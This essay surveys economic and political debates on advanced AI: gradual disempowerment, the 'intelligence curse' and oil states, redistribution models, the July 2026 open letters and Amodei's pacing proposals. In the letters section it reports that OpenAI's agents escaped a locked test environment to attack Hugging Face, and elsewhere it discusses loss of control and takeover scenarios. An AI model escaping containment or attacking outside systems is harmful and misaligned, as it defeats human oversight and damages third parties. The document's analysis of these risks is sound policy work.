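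Redistribution can make people more dependent on the state just as they lose their economic power over it. A government that gets, say, 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing what citizens earn and spend would soon run short of money in a general strike. If five AI companies supplied that 80 per cent instead, and the government paid every citizen an income out of it, nobody would be poor. But a strike would barely reduce the government's revenue, and the government could stop paying people who protest.

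Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, and taxing AI revenue. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because companies that comply give up some profit and so have a reason to evade them. They offer no probability of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. His estimate, like the survey figures on extinction, is a personal judgement.

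*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing during social upheaval. Chip factories need reliable power, foreign suppliers and political stability, so a severe enough crisis could halt AI progress too. However, institutions might fail ordinary people while still working well for AI companies, in which case AI progress would continue.

A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous, so a superintelligence that nobody can control would probably get rid of people before job losses became a concern. That may be right if progress is very fast. But gradual disempowerment needs only AI that is cheaper than people at most work, so it could begin earlier, and it could still happen if researchers found a way to prevent a sudden takeover.

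### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power. A rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil, needs its people's taxes less. Many economists think such countries tend to grow more slowly and govern worse, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to create an "intelligence curse" for the same reason. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a state that earns nothing from educated workers has little incentive to pay for schools.

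Oil states vary widely, however, in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, had a single autocrat for decades, and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty.

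Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. This supports the theory's claim that people need some hold over their rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people under AI, because a government with good enough surveillance and drones would not need to fear one.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Listhaug (2005) describes in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* how the state took a large part in oil production and designed its taxes to secure a big share of the income. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and that few countries are. They cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic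 did not. This finding is more encouraging than they allow, because many of the countries where people will use AI most are already democracies.

But Norway isn't an example of a state that has stopped needing its people. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms.

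The resource curse itself is also disputed. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds the average effect on growth less interesting than the variation between countries, since Norway and Botswana have done well while Nigeria and Venezuela have not. Benjamin Smith and David Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any harm oil does to democracy is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may recently have helped new democracies to last. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century.

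The history of oil is therefore weak evidence for an intelligence curse. Drago and Laine could answer that the comparison with oil understates the danger, because oil runs out and can't replace soldiers or officials, while AI keeps improving and could replace both. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on predictions about AI and gets little support from the history of oil.

### What economists' models leave out

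In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026), Kulveit considers most economic models of the world after AGI irrelevant or misleading. He accepts that their mathematics is usually correct, but objects that economists carry over assumptions from the human economy without noticing.

One such assumption is that property is secure. Ownership often amounts to an entry in a database, which has value only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. Restrepo's reply that people own land just as they own their labour does not address this problem. A government can seize a skilled worker's land and use it without her, but it needs her cooperation to use her skill.

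Economists also usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit points out that a five-year-old has preferences, but her parents can easily change them, often just by explaining the consequences. Adults might be in much the same position with a far more capable AI. Ruan similarly worries that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. What people bought and how they voted would then be poor evidence of what was good for them.

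Kulveit lists several institutions the models take for granted. The models separate capital from labour, although AI has features of both. Models of competition assume that competitors can be counted, which is hard when AI systems can copy themselves and merge. The models also assume that consumers are people. If AI systems owned capital and spent the proceeds on their own aims, output could rise sharply without benefiting anyone.

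To show how much this matters, Kulveit imagines an analysis that depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 per cent. This calculation understates how likely the conclusion is to be right, because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that one mistake overturns the result. In practice, assumptions can be linked, since a state strong enough to protect property could probably also regulate AI companies.

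He also picks a poor example, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which estimates productivity over ten years and isn't about AGI. Some economists have raised the problem themselves. In a 2018 paper that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that people might become too weak to defend their property rights. But the criticism does apply to most of the formal models, including Restrepo's, in which owners always receive what their property earns. An economist who commented on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* broadly agreed, and blamed academic journals for favouring papers that make small changes to familiar models.

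### Living without wages

Optimists reply that people don't need wages if they have income from capital or the state. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, thinks governments already know how to deal with mass unemployment. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that automation should weaken voters' usual objection to generous benefits, which is that the benefits and the taxes that pay for them discourage work. This would matter much less if machines did the work. An article quoted on a page from EIG, an American think tank, says that growth from AI would pay for redistribution, so redistribution is "a political challenge, not a policy or economic challenge".

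Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this arithmetic, because their doubts are about the politics. Optimists answer that voters wouldn't allow mass destitution. Noah Smith, for example, expects governments to step in before AI takes the land and energy people need. People who vote for a tax on AI companies aren't relying on anyone's kindness, since the state can force the companies to pay. A reader on the EIG page points out that American inequality fell a long way between the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century and the 1970s.

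This is evidence that democracies can redistribute. But throughout that period employers needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed soldiers, so it doesn't show what votes alone could achieve. Krugman thinks AI will probably do more harm in a country where wealth is already so concentrated, because the rich have used their influence to get policies that make them richer. He acknowledges that AI might provoke a backlash that reverses this.

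Such a backlash might come too late. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the public usually has to force the powerful to accept a social contract, and that American voters are anxious about AI but haven't yet turned against it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, voters will be angriest after they lose their jobs, when they have the least leverage. In a March 2026 poll that Bruenig cites, 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, though these would be harder to provide after AGI than direct income support, which only 17 per cent favoured.

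Another possibility is to give people a share of the capital in advance. In February 2026, on his blog Noahpinion, Smith proposed that the government take an ownership stake in companies, alongside policies to promote abundance and human work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital is enough to keep power. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so the example is less worrying for people who only want a secure income.

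### A model of redistribution

Growiec and colleagues compare ways of sharing the gains from transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Their model divides production into physical capital *K*, which includes computers and robots, and thinking, which either people (*H*) or AI software (*AI*) can do:

*Y = F(K, G(H, AI))*

*G* combines the two kinds of thinking, and *F* combines the result with physical capital to give output *Y*. Production needs both instructions and machines to carry them out. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, thinking becomes plentiful and the supply of machines limits output. The share of income that goes to the owners of physical capital then rises towards 100 per cent, while the shares for human thinking and AI software both fall towards zero.

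A "token tax" on the use of AI models would therefore help at first but raise a shrinking share of income. A land tax has the advantage that nobody can move land abroad, but natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today. A consumption tax works during the transition but may fail later if AI uses much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

Policies aimed at capital last longer, but not all keep up with growth automatically. Universal basic capital gives people shares they can't sell, while a basic income gives them money. Suppose capital income is 100 and the government either pays out a fixed 20 or gives the public a fifth of the capital. When capital income reaches 1,000, the fixed payment is still 20, but the public's fifth earns 200. A basic income can keep up only if the government taxes capital and raises the payment as capital income grows.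 Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against those increases, and to evade the tax or move their capital abroad if they can.

The model indicates which policies reduce inequality, but not by how much. It also leaves out politics, apart from that remark about lobbying, and assumes a government that can carry out any policy it chooses. Growiec and colleagues do consider that AI systems might come to control a growing share of capital. Inequality among people might then fall, but only because the whole human economy was becoming insignificant. In their worst case, AI ignores human property rights and could set people's incomes to zero. They leave this case out of the policy comparison, which assumes that humanity avoids a takeover.

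Basic capital meets Kulveit's objection better than basic income does. A government can let a payment shrink by doing nothing, but it has to act openly to take away shares that people already own. The protection is limited, because the state would probably run the fund and could still confiscate it. This protection would be strongest if people received their shares while employers still needed workers and the army still needed soldiers, because people could then resist attempts to weaken the scheme before it was well established.

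## Two open letters of July 2026

In July 2026, economists and AI company employees each published a short open letter asking for preparations for much more powerful AI. The economists were concerned about work and living standards, and the employees about losing control of the technology.

### "We Must Act Now"

The economists' four-sentence letter came out on 13 July. *We Must Act Now* (2026), the accompanying press release from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, lists the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek, Tom Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto. The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They think this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could displace workers on a large scale or greatly raise living standards. They want economists, policymakers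 and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI now, and to build the institutions needed to steer it towards complementing people.

More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories two days later. Their views differ widely. Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over a decade, signed alongside Korinek, who has modelled a collapse in wages. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, who fears a catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed such fears, also signed. Other signatories include Tyler Cowen, Paul Krugman and Jason Furman.

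The signatories could agree on the letter because it contains no forecast. Silicon Canals points out that its key verbs are "may" and "could", so nobody predicted mass unemployment by signing it. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Eight expected no change, five losses and three gains, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. The letter is better evidence that economists take the possibility of mass unemployment seriously than that they think it likely.

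Korinek, who is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Speed matters because an occupation that shrinks slowly can do so through retirement alone. If people work for 40 years, about an eighth of an occupation retires every five years. Firms could therefore halve an occupation over 20 years without dismissing anybody if they stopped hiring. If it halves in five years, about three in eight of its workers have to leave before they retire.

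The letter includes no specific request, as Platformer notes. Brynjolfsson has said one of his priorities is better data, which would help settle disputes like the one over young workers. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards wants to overhaul unemployment insurance and pay for displaced workers to move. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution suggests rewarding employers who hire young people and offering wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone who loses a job takes a lower-paid one. If the insurance covered half the loss, a worker who went from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would receive $10,000 a year.

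### Whether governments can steer AI

Noah Smith refused to sign. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he says the organisers might later publish detailed policies, and people would then associate him with proposals he had never seen. He also recognised the passage about complementing humans as Acemoglu's idea. Acemoglu has confirmed that he helped revise the text and couldn't have signed the original.

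Smith thinks steering AI in this way is practically impossible, because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions. In 1765, James Watt couldn't have known whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists. Smith concludes that a panel of experts would reward and punish research almost at random. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu replied that companies are already steering AI, because their pursuit of AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

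Smith's objection is strong against officials who try to pick the right inventions, but weaker against changes in incentives. Karger and colleagues cite researchers who argue that tax systems favour automation, because firms can deduct the cost of machines while governments tax labour. Suppose a worker and a machine each do the same job for $50,000 a year, and payroll tax adds $4,000 to the cost of the worker. The firm buys the machine even though it is no better. Acemoglu's proposal to tax labour and capital equally would remove that bias without anyone having to predict what AI will do. But it would make little difference once the machine cost $5,000 a year.

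Smith also argues that doing nothing may be the right economic policy, since even the employment rate for people aged 20 to 24 is about the same as before ChatGPT. That employment rate is a good reason not to restrict AI to protect workers yet, but a weaker reason to delay reforming unemployment insurance, because the reform would cost little extra if few people lose their jobs. Smith makes an exception for security, where he thinks AI is a severe threat and governments must act.

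### "Pacing the Frontier"

The AI employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that AI will then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They say society may need to buy time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

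The signatories want tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. The letter doesn't list these tools, but they would presumably include ways to check that others are keeping an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of new models, for example, each would need to verify what the other's data centres were doing.

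Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing even if all would rather slow down together. Axios also recounts the events before the letter. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment to attack Hugging Face.

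akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories, had 1,134 names by the end of the first day, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Most employees therefore didn't sign, but many of the most senior researchers did, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

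The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll says the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another colleague, Vie McCoy, opposes stopping altogether.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter understates the danger. He objects to its opening statement that a good future "is not guaranteed", because by his account experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubts that security measures or oversight could restrain a self-improving superintelligence, and would rather nobody built one. Mowshowitz shares some of these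 complaints, but thinks the letter needed milder language to attract so many signatures.

### The 2023 statement, and who signed both letters

The best-known earlier warning was much blunter. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, including Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a 22-word statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Critics complained that AI was already doing harm through biased algorithms, exploited labour and heavy use of resources, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*.

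Unlike the 2023 signatories, who mentioned extinction but proposed no particular policy, the employees in 2026 made a particular request and didn't mention extinction. They didn't mention jobs either, and the economists didn't mention loss of control, so someone could accept either of the 2026 letters and reject the other.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the employees' letter and, according to Silicon Canals, the economists' letter too. Sarah Friar of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google signed the economists' letter, but neither is among the senior names at the top of the employees' list. More people may have signed both, because 267 of the 1,134 people on that list were anonymous. Some of the employees who signed have also written about work. They include Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who compared AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Tyna Eloundou, whose scores economists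 use to measure exposure to AI.

### Retraining or income

Karger and colleagues asked the economists in their survey about six policies. Retraining for people whose jobs are at high risk of automation was the most popular, with 71.8 per cent in favour, while 37.4 per cent supported a universal basic income and 13.7 per cent a job guarantee. Public support for the latter two was higher, at 47.9 and 57.1 per cent respectively.

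Some evidence suggests that retraining works. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade shortened their unemployment by more than three months and raised their total earnings by over $18,000 on average. But those workers had other jobs to move to. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects labour force participation to fall by 3.5 percentage points by 2030, and Karger and colleagues report that retraining would raise participation by only one point. Economists also gave the policy a 10 per cent chance of becoming law.

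They expected a basic income to lower participation by two percentage points. Trials have generally found smaller effects, as Growiec and colleagues note, but no country has made such a programme permanent. Lower participation would matter little if machines did nearly all the work, and Growiec and colleagues accept that some form of basic income may then become necessary. The preference for retraining therefore makes much more sense for people who expect AI to change work than for those who expect it to make work worthless.

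### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has proposed policies for both problems. In 2025 he suggested AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research. Anthropic also proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net.

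His November essay is about safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements for a law on the most advanced AI:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to accept testing and audits.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without restraint.
- Government and industry would control the overall pace of development.

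Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. If each model takes four months to build and all work on the next one stops during a 90-day wait, each generation would take seven months instead of four. In practice the delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026).

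Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build AI safely. Soares would reject the last claim, so the two men disagree about whether slower development is enough.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. This is a reasonable worry about audits, because a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. It applies less to the speed limit, because a compulsory wait hurts the leading company most by giving its rivals time to catch up. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on the plan the same day that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits. Their agreement could mean that the danger is real,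 or that all the large companies would gain from the rules.

Dave Karpf (2026) raised a different objection to Amodei's first essay on pacing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' behaviour. But he thinks the industry shouldn't police itself, least of all under the guidance of Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to go public. This is an argument for independent regulators, who could still adopt Amodei's measures.

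The measures may not become law soon. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the November plan was poorly received. The plan's prospects may change in January, when Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress.

### Measures that serve both concerns, and measures that conflict

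| Measure | Effect on workers | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps while there are jobs to move to | Almost none |
| Basic income | Replaces some lost wages | Almost none |
| Safety tests before release | Little, unless they delay the release | May reveal a dangerous model in time |
| A wait before a model helps build the next | Delays more capable AI | Gives more time to find faults |
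| Limits on data centres | Save energy and land for people, and slow automation | Slow the training of larger models |
| Public money to speed up AI | Faster growth, but less time to adapt | Leaves less time for safety research |

Limits on data centres, which Smith supports for economic reasons, are the clearest example of a measure that could help with both job displacement and extinction risk. A tax on compute, like the chip tax Jones considers, would also make it more expensive to replace workers and to train larger models, but 45.9 per cent of the economists in the survey opposed one. Either measure would be weaker if only one country adopted it.

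Slower deployment is less straightforward, because slowing the use of AI differs from slowing its development. A law limiting how quickly firms could replace staff with AI would give workers longer to adjust, but a laboratory could still train more dangerous models privately. Amodei's wait, by contrast, slows the building of the next model but leaves firms free to automate with the current one.

Better information would help both groups, and neither would have to give up much. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, wants companies to disclose more about how they train AI and use it internally. If those disclosures also covered the tasks customers hand over to AI, Brynjolfsson would have some of the data he wants.

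Sharing AI's profits could make the two aims conflict. Platformer reports bipartisan support in the United States for a public wealth fund paid for by AI companies. Such a fund could replace some lost wages, but voters whose income depended on those companies would lose money whenever the government blocked a model, so they might accept more risk.

The conflict is sharpest over public spending. The six policies in the survey included a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI research and build AI infrastructure. Economists expected it to raise growth by 0.2 percentage points, the same as they expected from retraining. Jones thinks a similar sum, $100 billion a year, is easy to justify for making AI safer. A government could pay for both, but speeding up AI research would leave less time for the safety work to succeed.
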